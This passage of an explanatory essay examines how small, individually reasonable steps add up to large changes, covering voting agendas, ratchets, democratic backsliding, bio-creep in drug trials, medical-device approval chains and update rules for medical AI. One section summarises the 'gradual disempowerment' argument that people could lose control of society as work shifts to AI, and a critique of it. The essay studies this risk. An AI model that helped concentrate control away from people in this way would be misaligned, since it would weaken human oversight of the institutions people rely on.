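Where proposals need a majority, a proposer can also change who loses at each vote. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland showed in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints* (1992) that a government controlling the agenda can use this tactic to win majorities for a series of reforms that leaves most voters worse off.

In a simple example, three equally large groups of workers, A, B and C, each work at a different loss-making state factory. Closing a factory costs its workers 5 and saves each of the other groups 3 in taxes. The government wants to close the factories of A and B.

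| Proposal | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close A's factory | −5 | +3 | +3 | Passes 2–1 |
| Close B's factory | +3 | −5 | +3 | Passes 2–1 |
| Close both together | −2 | −2 | +6 | Fails 1–2 |

B's workers may well foresee the second vote, but they still do better by supporting the first closure. A and C each gain 3 from closing B's factory whether or not A's is still open, so B will lose the second vote either way. B therefore ends up at −2 if it supports closing A's factory and at −5 if it helps to defeat that closure. A and B could keep both factories open by promising to oppose both closures, but once A's factory had survived the first vote, A would gain 3 by breaking the promise.

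The package may still be worthwhile. It produces a total gain of 2 across the three groups, so C could compensate the others and still be better off.

### Refusing the first slice

Opponents who expect more slices can refuse the first. The economist David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) explains why others may believe such a refusal, even when the first demand is tiny. Suppose a stronger party demands a tribute of 1 and points out that fighting would cost the victim 10. The victim can reply that paying once gives up the only natural stopping place. Zero stands out from all other amounts, so both sides can recognise it as a boundary without discussing it, which makes it what economists call a Schelling point. No such boundary separates a tribute of 3 from a tribute of 4. Paying the first tribute therefore invites later demands and risks a fight over them. Once the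 victim counts these, the cost of paying is closer to 20 than to 1, and fighting at a cost of 10 is reasonable.

This defence works only if refusing once makes later demands less likely, which was not true for the workers at B's factory. It also leads people to reject changes they would like. In an example from *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that reform would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it blocks the reform, and both groups keep a system they like less.

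As an invented example, suppose the elite gains 5 a year under absolutism, 7 under a constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. If it moves to a constitutional monarchy and democracy follows after one year, it gains 9 over the first two years, compared with 10 under absolutism. Every year after that, it gains 3 less than it would have under absolutism.

The elite in this example correctly predicts what would follow, because the first step changes who decides the next one, but voters in other cases may be wrong. If a proposal benefits a voter by 2 but has a 15% chance of leading to changes that harm the voter by 20, the expected later loss is 3. That exceeds the benefit, so a cautious voter refuses. In 85 cases out of 100, the harmful changes would not have followed, and the voter has given up the benefit needlessly. If voters reason like this about every small reform, they lose much of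 what Lindblom valued in small steps.

### Would traders refuse it?

In a decision market, a harmful first slice fails only if traders price in the harm. Two participants on the Ethereum Research forum debated whether traders would do so in organisations whose decision markets use the price of the organisation's own token as the measure. The debate took place in replies to an August 2026 post, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*.

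One commenter argued that if an organisation passed a proposal that takes 2% of its value for the proposer, traders would mark its token down by much more than 2%, because they would expect more of the same. The commenter quoted Friedman's tribute argument and gave a real example. Someone had asked Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration project, for a developer job at above-market pay, although it had no vacancy and was cutting costs. The hire might have cost 1 or 2% of Kleros's value, but the commenter would have wanted a 5 to 10% discount on its token if the proposal passed, since passage would mean that Kleros now hired on politics rather than skill.

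The respondent objected that Friedman's victim has no rule left after abandoning zero, whereas a decision market still has its adoption margin. Each proposal faces the same test, and approving a bad one does not make it arbitrary to refuse the next. The commenter answered that approving a bad proposal would still suggest that such proposals could succeed in that organisation. The respondent accepted this but asked why a weakness shown in one decision should persist in later, separate ones. A successful extraction might encourage imitators, but it might also bring closer scrutiny and stricter rules for submitting proposals.

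The disagreement is about whether passing a proposal changes what traders expect afterwards. Suppose a token is worth 100 if nobody extracts anything, and a proposal would extract 2. If traders expect later proposals to extract another 8 whether or not this one passes, the token is worth 92 if it fails and 90 if it passes. The gap is 2, so the expected later losses don't affect the decision. If traders expect those losses only if this proposal passes, the prices are 100 and 90, and the proposal looks five times as harmful as it would alone. The discount of 5 to 10% is one person's estimate of their own behaviour, so it does not show which case is more common.

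The respondent also identified a conflict with another aim of market design, which is for the price gap to measure only what a proposal causes. Designers can get closer to this aim by sometimes deciding at random whether to carry a proposal out, but that would remove any discount based on what a proposal's passage reveals rather than causes. The respondent added that even a large discount may not defeat a proposal, because many holders would rather keep their tokens than sell at the market price.

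Traders' foresight can protect only what the welfare index measures. In the earlier example, the index omits privacy. If traders expect one proposal that trades privacy for income to lead to others like it, they will also expect more income. Their foresight will then lead them to bid up the price conditional on the first proposal passing, which makes it easier to pass.

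## Ratchets: why adopted steps are seldom reversed

Drift does more harm because institutions often undo bad steps less readily than they adopt them. A *ratchet* is a process that makes steps in one direction easier to take than to reverse. It can produce steady movement even when people propose changes in both directions equally often.

Suppose a city council considers 100 proposals about parking, 50 to add a restriction and 50 to remove one. It adopts 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so it adds 40 restrictions and removes 20, a net increase of 20. If every proposal instead had a 60% chance of adoption, the council would still adopt about 60, but the net change would average zero, and chance would typically leave the total about five restrictions above or below where it started. The proposals are evenly balanced in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the council's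 approval rates.

At these rates, the council would stay where it was only if it received twice as many proposals to remove restrictions as to add them. But the rates may change. Suppose each net step towards strictness makes the council one percentage point less likely to add a restriction and one point more likely to remove one. Both rates reach 60% when the council is 20 steps stricter, and the drift levels off there. Without that resistance, the council would be 200 steps stricter after 1,000 proposals. Much of the debate about real ratchets is over whether such resistance appears and how soon.

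### New beneficiaries and agencies

A new programme creates a group who would lose from its repeal. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) describes many ways one decision can make a later one more likely, and several also help explain why the first decision lasts. Families who start using a school choice scheme, for example, become voters who favour keeping and expanding it. They now have something to lose, whereas before the scheme existed they had only a possible gain to campaign for. People mobilise more easily against losses, according to research by the political scientist John Mark Hansen that Volokh cites.

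The people who run a programme have a similar interest. In October 1994 California's prison guards gave $425,000 to the campaign of Governor Pete Wilson, whose support for longer sentences meant jobs for thousands more guards.

A step can also shrink the group that would resist the next one. Volokh gives a hypothetical example in which half of a state's residents own guns. Twenty percent of owners and 75% of everyone else support a handgun ban, so it fails with 47.5% support. The state instead requires new buyers to take expensive safety classes. Existing owners hardly object, because the rule doesn't affect them. Over the years fewer people become gun owners, and owners fall to 40% of the population. The ban now has 53% support, although neither group has changed its views. The effect could be weaker in practice, because the remaining owners may feel embattled and fight harder.

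### Sunk costs

Money already spent can make a step harder to reverse, even when nobody reasons badly. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of the public oppose them on principle, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. But 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against either plan because of the cost. Cameras alone therefore pass with 56%, while cameras with face recognition would get only 42%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, and support for it rises to 60%.

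The same figures help explain why the cameras stay up. At first 44% of the public opposed them, but more than half of those opponents objected only to the price. Once the city has paid, removing the cameras would not recover the money. If they cost almost nothing to run, only the 20% who object on principle still have a reason to remove them. The narrowly approved proposal is then safe from reversal, at least until the equipment wears out and the city has to decide whether to pay again.

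Governments also need to learn how to run a programme only once. Volokh points out that officials may learn from a small school choice scheme which schools to include and how to supervise them. Voters who liked the idea of a larger scheme but expected the government to bungle it may then support one. If the small scheme fails, they may become more sceptical.

### Changed attitudes

People sometimes take a law's existence as evidence that it is good. In a survey reported in 1993, 43% of respondents supported racial preferences in federal contracting. When the researchers told respondents that Congress had already enacted such preferences, support was 57%. Volokh, who cites the survey, suggests that busy people sensibly use the law as a guide on questions they haven't studied. He expects the effect to be strongest where the subject is complex, few voters hold firm views and the public trusts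 the lawmakers. The survey recorded an immediate response, so it doesn't show that opinions changed permanently.

Courts can also treat earlier steps as a guide. In *Baker v. State* (1999), the Vermont Supreme Court required the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. The state had argued that it could prefer opposite-sex couples as parents. The court replied that the legislature itself had removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996, and it also cited a 1992 law against discrimination. Legislators who voted for those narrower measures had, perhaps without meaning to, weakened the state's case against a broader one. A ratchet can also extend and protect changes that many people welcome.

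One decision's influence on another is rarely this easy to see. Governments in England, New York City and Australia first registered guns and later confiscated some of them, but public opinion may already have been moving toward confiscation when they adopted registration. Volokh avoided basing his argument on historical cases for this reason. Even in *Baker*, the court might have reached the same result without the earlier laws.

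### Today's decision as tomorrow's default

An adopted policy can be hard to reverse even when it changes nobody's preferences. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) studies groups that bargain repeatedly while circumstances change, with each agreement staying in force until they reach another. The basic model has two parties and two policies, and either party can block a change.

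The economists' working version, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2011), illustrates the problem with an example about recession spending. Suppose extra spending during a one-year recession is worth 3 to both liberals and conservatives. In each normal year afterwards, it is worth 1 to the liberals and −1 to the conservatives. Both expect five normal years before a boom, when everyone will want to cut it. If the conservatives agree to the spending, the liberals will veto any cut until the boom arrives. The conservatives would gain 3 and then lose 5, so they refuse, although both parties want the extra spending during the recession. For the same reason, the liberals may refuse a cut during a boom.

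This caution reinforces itself, because parties that expect more disagreement also expect the current policy to last longer, which gives each more reason to hold out for the policy it prefers. Dziuda and Loeper prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient parties never reach an agreement, even if their preferences are almost identical.

In the model, policy is hard to change in either direction, so this alone doesn't produce a ratchet. But if the recession were bad enough to make the spending worth 6, the conservatives would agree to it, even knowing they couldn't cut it for five years. This suggests that one-way steps are likely to get through in an emergency, which can overcome objections that would normally stop a policy. The default then keeps the policy in place after the emergency ends.

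An institution might try to prevent this by making spending harder to raise than to cut. Under the US budget rules that Dziuda and Loeper describe, a measure that raises spending needs 60% of the votes, while one that reduces the deficit needs a simple majority. They found that such a rule can backfire, because supporters of a programme fight a cut harder when they know they would struggle to reverse it. In their model the problem disappears when a simple majority can both adopt and repeal a policy. The deciding voter can then support a measure and reverse it whenever circumstances change. An automatic expiry date can also help, because both parties would vote for the recession spending if it ended after a year.

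### Do crises leave governments larger?

The best-known claim about ratchets is that governments grow in crises and don't shrink back afterwards. The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman made the case in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). By their figures, public spending was about 13% of national product in 1910, 26% in 1920, 30% in 1938 and 37% in 1955. They argued that spending is normally limited by how much tax voters will tolerate, but that war raises this tolerance and people are still used to the higher taxes when peace returns.

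The American economist Robert Higgs extended the argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He thought spending was a poor measure of what crises leave behind, because governments also keep the legal powers and methods they acquire. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law, to close the banks in March 1933. During the Second World War, Congress made employers deduct income tax from most workers' wages, and employers still do. In 1942 testimony that Volokh quotes, a representative of the National Lawyers Guild had warned that legislators tend to extend taxes that are easy to collect.

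US spending figures give the claim mixed support. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion a year in the mid-1920s, four times the pre-war level, or about two and a half times after inflation. But much of the increase paid for interest on the war debt and support for veterans, which are lasting costs of the war rather than signs that the government had taken on more peacetime work.

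The Second World War raised federal spending from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to 43% in 1944. Spending fell below 12% by 1948, then reached 20% in 1953, during the Korean War and the military build-up against the Soviet Union. The apparent ratchet from 1940 is therefore large if measured to 1953 but very small if measured to 1948. The Covid-19 pandemic falls between these cases, with federal spending rising from 21% of GDP in 2019 to 31% in 2020 and then falling to about 23% by 2024.

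Sweden weakens the claim further. It stayed out of both world wars, yet its public spending grew from roughly 10% of GDP before the first to about 60% in 1980. Most of that growth must have had causes other than war, and the same causes may explain part of the British rise that Peacock and Wiseman attributed to war. Sweden also shows that a large state can shrink. After a financial crisis in the early 1990s, its governments cut spending from nearly 70% of GDP in 1993 to about 50% by 2007.

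Some agencies have disappeared. From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It had its own staff, and most of the large airlines and their unions defended it. Congress nevertheless voted in 1978 to end the board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Alfred Kahn, who wrote about the Ithaca railway, chaired it in 1977 and 1978 and pressed for deregulation. Reformers had unusually good evidence, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged much less.

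These cases support a limited version of the claim. Crises often leave behind new powers, debts and ways of raising money, but total spending sometimes falls most of the way back, and determined reformers can abolish even a well-defended agency.

### Steps that change the gate

A policy change is harder to reverse when earlier steps have changed the institutions that would have to approve the reversal. The reformers who deregulated the airlines did not face this problem, because they could still use Congress in the ordinary way. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups have become less common since the Cold War, while elected leaders more often weaken the checks on their power one at a time. They typically do this through parliaments, referendums and courts, so the changes look lawful.

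In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg call the slow version of this process "constitutional retrogression". It damages competitive elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law together. Many of the individual changes resemble legitimate measures in healthy democracies, so opponents find it hard to say which one they should resist.

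Hungary is a standard example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the party-list vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. It changed the rules so that it could nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement, restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The Constitutional Court and the European Union's highest court ruled against the new retirement age in 2012, but by then others held many of the senior posts. Parliament passed a new electoral law, and in 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the list vote.

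Hungary is a better example of a ratchet than of drift. A party with two-thirds of the seats could have passed the whole programme in one vote, so it didn't need small steps to get the programme through parliament. Deliberately splitting it up may still have softened the reaction from voters and other European governments.

Poland shows what can happen when voters try to reverse earlier changes. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees. It lost its majority in October 2023, and the next year the new parliament passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal. Instead of signing them, President Andrzej Duda, whom Law and Justice had backed, sent them for review to the Tribunal, whose judges could then rule on a reform aimed at themselves.

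Futarchy has a similar problem, because a market might approve a proposal that raises measured welfare by changing the measurement. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson has a legislature amend the measure. His 2013 paper added an explicit rule that markets should not be able to approve proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. He was also wary of letting markets alter the political process that sets the definition. If two countries negotiated a treaty under which each would count the other's welfare as part of its own, he suggested that voters' representatives decide on the new definition and markets decide on the rest of the treaty.

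The rule works best against open changes to the definition. Suppose the welfare index counts crimes reported to the police, and someone proposes closing half the police stations. Fewer victims would report crimes, so traders might correctly expect the index to rise, even though the proposal leaves the definition unchanged. A court could disqualify the proposal for its effect on the figures, but many ordinary policies affect how people report crime, illness or income. The word "substantially" also allows a series of changes that are each too small to trigger the rule.

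Hanson wanted the agencies that measure welfare to be independent of other institutions, which would make the figures harder to manipulate. He also acknowledged that if the welfare index itself is flawed, elected representatives may correct it too slowly to prevent harm. This weakness matters more when decisions are hard to reverse.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most far-reaching ratchet argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through a long series of sensible decisions to hand work to AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

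They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people, which is easier to overlook. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumers, who depend mainly on wages, account for about 70% of spending. Firms therefore have to attract workers and please customers. If AI does most of the work, firms will depend less on both, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

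Competition drives the individual steps. Suppose a retailer lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system decides faster and better than the staff. Its rivals must do the same or lose business. Young people see little point in learning a job that AI will soon do, and employers see little point in training them. After some years, few people could take the work back. Firms that gain from the change can also spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes restrictions less likely.

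Kulveit and colleagues add that the early stages might feel like prosperity. People could grow richer through share ownership or government payments while their influence over economic decisions shrank. GDP would keep rising, so anyone who judged the economy by it would see no reason to reverse course. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

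*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may act before the technology is ready, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict over AI, and a future that may branch, reverse or change abruptly instead of moving gradually in one direction.

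This criticism weakens any claim that disempowerment will follow automatically from present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance. They think people might try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position, but that the growing wealth of AI-driven companies would undermine the attempt. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will push back while they still can. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but doesn't show that it would come early enough or succeed.

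The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike offers some support to both sides. After 148 days, the writers won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička expects this kind of organised opposition. But the strike worked because the studios could not get the scripts they needed without writers. A studio with AI that wrote equally good scripts would have had much less reason to settle.

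## Judging each change only against the one before

Reviewers could stop a drift if they saw how far it had gone, but many compare each proposal only with the current policy. They have good reasons to, since the current policy is what the proposal would replace and is the easiest thing to observe. Similarly, a doctor choosing between today's standard drug and a new one has little use for the cure rate of a drug nobody has prescribed since 1985. But this comparison measures only one step, so reviewers can judge every step correctly without learning how far the policy has moved in total.

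### Do reviewers accept misconduct that grows slowly?

Some psychologists have also suspected that people overlook gradual change even when they have a fixed standard to apply. Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported four experiments on this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies, and approved or rejected estimates of its contents. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%.

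For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for people who had seen the jump. Between the first $14 estimate and the last, the approval rate rose from 26% to 61% in the gradual group and from 3% to 37% in the other.

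Greed could explain some of these approvals. A $14 estimate paid the approver 56 cents and carried an average fine of 50 cents, so even someone who knew it was false would profit slightly, on average, by approving it. Two of the later experiments changed the rewards, but the gap remained.

| Approvers' reward | Approval after gradual rise | Approval after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved estimates (first experiment) | 52% | 24% |
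| Share of approved estimates (third experiment) | 56% | 32% |
| Flat fee (third experiment) | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct judgement (fourth experiment) | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants judged twelve estimates and then made their own. Those who had seen the gradual rise thought the jar held $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, but this was still well below $14.

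The result may have another explanation, because nobody told the approvers the true values between rounds. People in the sudden-jump group had seen ten accurate estimates next to ten photographs, which would have helped them learn what $10 of pennies looks like. The other group had seen estimates that were more than 10% too high from the fourth round onwards. They may have approved more false estimates because they had worse information, rather than because they had grown more tolerant. Even so, an auditor who relies mainly on last year's accounts would be in a similar position.

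A more serious reason for doubt now is that a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original results. Max Bazerman, who took part in the replication, wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators describe the data behind their joint papers. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data. Three months after his statement, Harvard revoked Gino's tenure following an investigation into alleged misconduct in other papers, as GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported. Gino denies the allegations.

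*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which auditors assessed the risk of fraud at a company. They rated the risk higher when the chief financial officer was unkind and aggressive about earnings, but whether an executive had already broken a minor rule made no difference to their ratings. In a companion experiment with 134 corporate controllers and executive MBAs, those who had broken a minor rule were no more likely to go on to overstate earnings, and under an aggressive boss they were less likely to. These experiments test whether one small offence leads to a large one, which is not quite the same as testing whether offences grow gradually.

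Research on people's own dishonesty is divided too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated about twice as often when the opportunities grew gradually. But PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies in which people were more willing to bribe when the chance came all at once.

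It is an open question whether reviewers are psychologically blind to gradual change. Drift can happen either way, because even an alert reviewer can approve a harmful series of changes if the rules or the reviewer's own expectations keep moving the baseline.

### Voters who come to expect worse

Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, describe voters who notice and dislike every attack on democratic norms but may still reward the politician responsible. In their model, voters judge an incumbent partly by comparing what happens with what they had expected. An early attack harms voters but also makes them expect worse. If the incumbent then goes no further, the outcome is better than they had expected, and their relief can outweigh the harm.

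An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the quality of democracy starts at 100, and voters' approval equals the final quality plus the amount by which it exceeds their expectations. At first, voters see a 10% chance that the president will do enough damage to lower quality to 50, so they expect 95 on average. If the president does nothing, quality stays at 100, and approval is 100 + 5 = 105.

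Now the president defies a court ruling, which lowers quality to 95. Voters see an even chance that the president will go on to do serious damage and lower it to 45, so they expect 70. The president does no further damage, so quality stays at 95, which is 25 better than expected, and approval is 95 + 25 = 120. The president has gained 15 points of approval by damaging democracy.

Unlike an ordinary rolling baseline, the voters' baseline in this example falls well below the new state, dropping from 95 to 70 while quality drops only from 100 to 95. Grillo and Prato stress that this can happen even when most citizens and most politicians value democracy for its own sake, and that it depends on opposition to backsliding, since voters who did not mind backsliding would feel no relief. Voters must also be uncertain how far the president will go. If they knew exactly from the start, they would learn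 nothing new from the first attack.

The model shows that such a reaction is possible, but not how common it is. The result also depends on how heavily voters weigh the surprise. If the voters in the example gave it only a tenth as much weight as the outcome, approval would be 100.5 without the attack and 97.5 with it, so the president would do better to leave the court alone.

### Drugs that are "not much worse"

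The same problem can occur in drug testing, where statisticians call it *bio-creep*. Once an effective treatment exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so a company tests its new drug against the current one. The new drug can be worth having even if it works slightly less well, because it may have fewer side effects or cost less. In a *non-inferiority trial*, the company therefore has to show only that the new drug is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the comparator for the next, effectiveness can decline from trial to trial.

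Suppose the standard drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and the allowed margin is 5 percentage points. The first replacement cures 65%, the second 60%, the third 55% and the fourth 50%. Each is within 5 points of the drug before it, but the last is no better than a placebo.

This worst case is very unlikely in properly run trials. A company normally has to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above the margin. A drug that is really 5 points worse passes such a trial only about 2.5% of the time. If each round tests one such drug, the chance that four in a row pass is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million.

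A drug with a smaller loss is far more likely to pass. A company would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of passing with an equally good drug. In a trial of that size, a drug that is really 2 points worse passes about half the time. Ten such replacements would eliminate the 20-point advantage over placebo.

Whether this drift happens depends on which drugs companies bring to trial. In 2010, the epidemiologist Darius Soonawala and colleagues pooled 170 published non-inferiority trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, about as effective as the old ones. Companies have commercial reasons to develop drugs that work, and small random gains and losses add up much more slowly than repeated losses. Published trials may overstate the new drugs' effectiveness somewhat, since companies have less reason to publish failures.

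Also in 2010, the biostatisticians Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson simulated long series of non-inferiority trials, varying the quality of the new drugs and the choice of comparator. Bio-creep was rare as long as the comparator still worked as well as it did when researchers last tested it against a placebo, which non-inferiority trials assume. When that assumption failed, bio-creep became a real danger.

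Antibiotic trials show how judging each change only against the one before can fail. A drug that once cured 70% of patients may cure only 58% after bacteria become resistant to it. A new drug that cures 53% is still within 5 points of the old one, but a trial with no placebo group cannot show that the new drug is only 3 points better than a placebo.

One remedy is to compare each new drug with the original, or with the best drug so far. With the 70% drug as a permanent comparator, a replacement that cures 65% is acceptable and one that cures 60% is not, however many drugs came in between. But a new trial against the original may be impractical if it has gone out of production, or misleading if doctors now treat sicker patients. Regulators can also set the margin as a share of the comparator's advantage over placebo. This slows the decline but doesn't end it if the comparator keeps changing.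 If each drug has to keep at least half of its predecessor's advantage, the original 20-point advantage can fall to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 points.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

US medical device law creates this kind of chain. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell most moderate-risk devices once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the *predicate*. The new device must have the same purpose as the predicate, and its technology must be the same or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question. The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an older device, and so on back to products sold before Congress created the system in 1976. Companies never had to show the FDA that those original products were safe and effective.

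In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that substantial equivalence was not a reliable test of safety and effectiveness, and it advised the FDA to replace the system based on it. The FDA kept the system. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies to add up the changes they make to their own devices, but this does not limit cumulative change across a chain of products from several companies.

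The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, became the best-known example. Both surfaces of its joint were metal and could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy sold it in the United States without first testing it in a clinical trial. It recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Roughly 93,000 people had received an ASR hip.

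Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. There were so many because a company can cite several predicates at once, taking the cup from one and the head from another. Every part can then resemble something already on sale, even if no surgeon has implanted the combination. Some of the earlier devices were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely stopped using by the end of the 1970s. In 2016 the FDA began to require clinical evidence for metal-on-metal hip replacements.

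A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues suggests that faults can pass down these chains. It examined devices that had reached the market through the 510(k) route and later had a Class I recall, the category for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 such devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Similar devices that had not been recalled were about a sixth as likely to have relied on such a predicate.

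The hip and the recalls differ from the drug example, where bio-creep requires every new product to be a little worse than the last. A chain of devices can do harm without that decline, because equivalence to an unsafe device is no evidence of safety.

### Approving updates to medical AI

Software raises the same difficulty much faster, since a company can update a program every month. For years the FDA approved only "locked" medical AI, which always gives the same output for the same input, and it usually required a new review for any significant change. In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested that the agency could instead approve a plan for future changes. The company would then release updates that met the plan's conditions without seeking approval again. In December 2022 Congress gave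 the FDA explicit power to accept such plans.

The 2019 document did not specify the conditions. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) treated this as a problem about long series of approvals and compared several possible policies in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Emerson had also worked on the drug simulations.

One example is software that sorts patients into those with a condition and those without it. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In this example, an update is acceptable relative to an older version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. This allows sensible trades, such as a small loss of specificity for a large gain in sensitivity.

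Repeated trades between sensitivity and specificity can leave the software worse on both. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when the FDA cleared it. One update might change these to 83% and 90%, and the next might change them to 84% and 86%. Each update loses 4 points on one measure and gains 1 on the other, so each is acceptable relative to the version before. After the two updates, the software would be 3 points worse than the original on both measures. Ten such pairs would bring it down to 57% and 59%, not much better than tossing a coin.

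Feng and colleagues compared six policies, which differ mainly in what an update has to match.

| Policy | Comparison | Limit on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None; every update passes | None |
| Reset | Current version | 5% error rate in each test, no limit on the total |
| Baseline | First version | 5% error rate in each test, no limit on the total |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Every version approved so far | At most 0.2 bad approvals expected in any window of 15 periods |
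| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | Every version approved so far | As for BAC, but the allowance grows as the software improves |
| Fixed | None; no update passes | No mistakes and no improvement |

A *bad approval* is the adoption of an update that is unacceptable relative to at least one version approved earlier. In the ContaCT series, the second update is acceptable relative to the first but worse than the original on both measures, so adopting it would be a bad approval. Under a policy with no bad approvals, neither measure could fall more than 5 points below the best level that any approved version had reached.

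Chance errors can accumulate when BAC tests an update against many older versions, and also when it tests many updates. To limit the first kind of error, BAC compares the update with the oldest version, then the next oldest, and stops as soon as the update fails. A bad update can pass only if it gets through the first comparison it should fail, so the risk of a mistake is no greater than the error rate of that one test, however many versions there are.

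For the second, BAC has an error allowance of 0.2. Each new update uses up part of it, and the policy recovers that part once the test leaves the 15-period window. If BAC divided the allowance evenly, it would test each update at an error rate of about 1.3%, much stricter than Reset's 5%. Without the window, the allowance would eventually run out and no further update could pass. But because the window restores the allowance, mistakes can still accumulate over a long time. Over 200 periods, BAC could make two or three bad approvals on average and still meet its guarantee.

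BABR lets companies earn a larger allowance. It names an approved version as a new *benchmark* if that version proves better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for being slightly worse. The expected number of bad approvals may then be up to 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks in the window), so four new benchmarks allow one bad approval. A second limit of the same form applies to benchmarks that the policy names by mistake. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

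They then ran five sets of simulations, with 50 runs of each. The first was designed to cause bio-creep. Over 200 periods, a company kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Under Reset, the software consistently deteriorated, and both measures ended well below their starting levels. BAC and BABR kept the decline under control.

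The second simulation shows a weakness of a fixed baseline. The proposed updates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of getting worse and ten of getting better. Baseline made the most mistakes and had the worst average performance. Once the software was much better than its first version, almost any update could beat that version, so Baseline accepted bad updates nearly as often as Blind did. Reset, which had failed in the first simulation, had the highest average performance here. It requires less evidence than BAC and BABR, so it adopted more of the good updates.

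In the third, a company retrained the same program on a growing set of patient records. Blind adopted improvements fastest because the changes it let through did little harm. Reset, Baseline, BAC and BABR performed about equally well, because a policy that missed one small improvement could adopt a larger one later.

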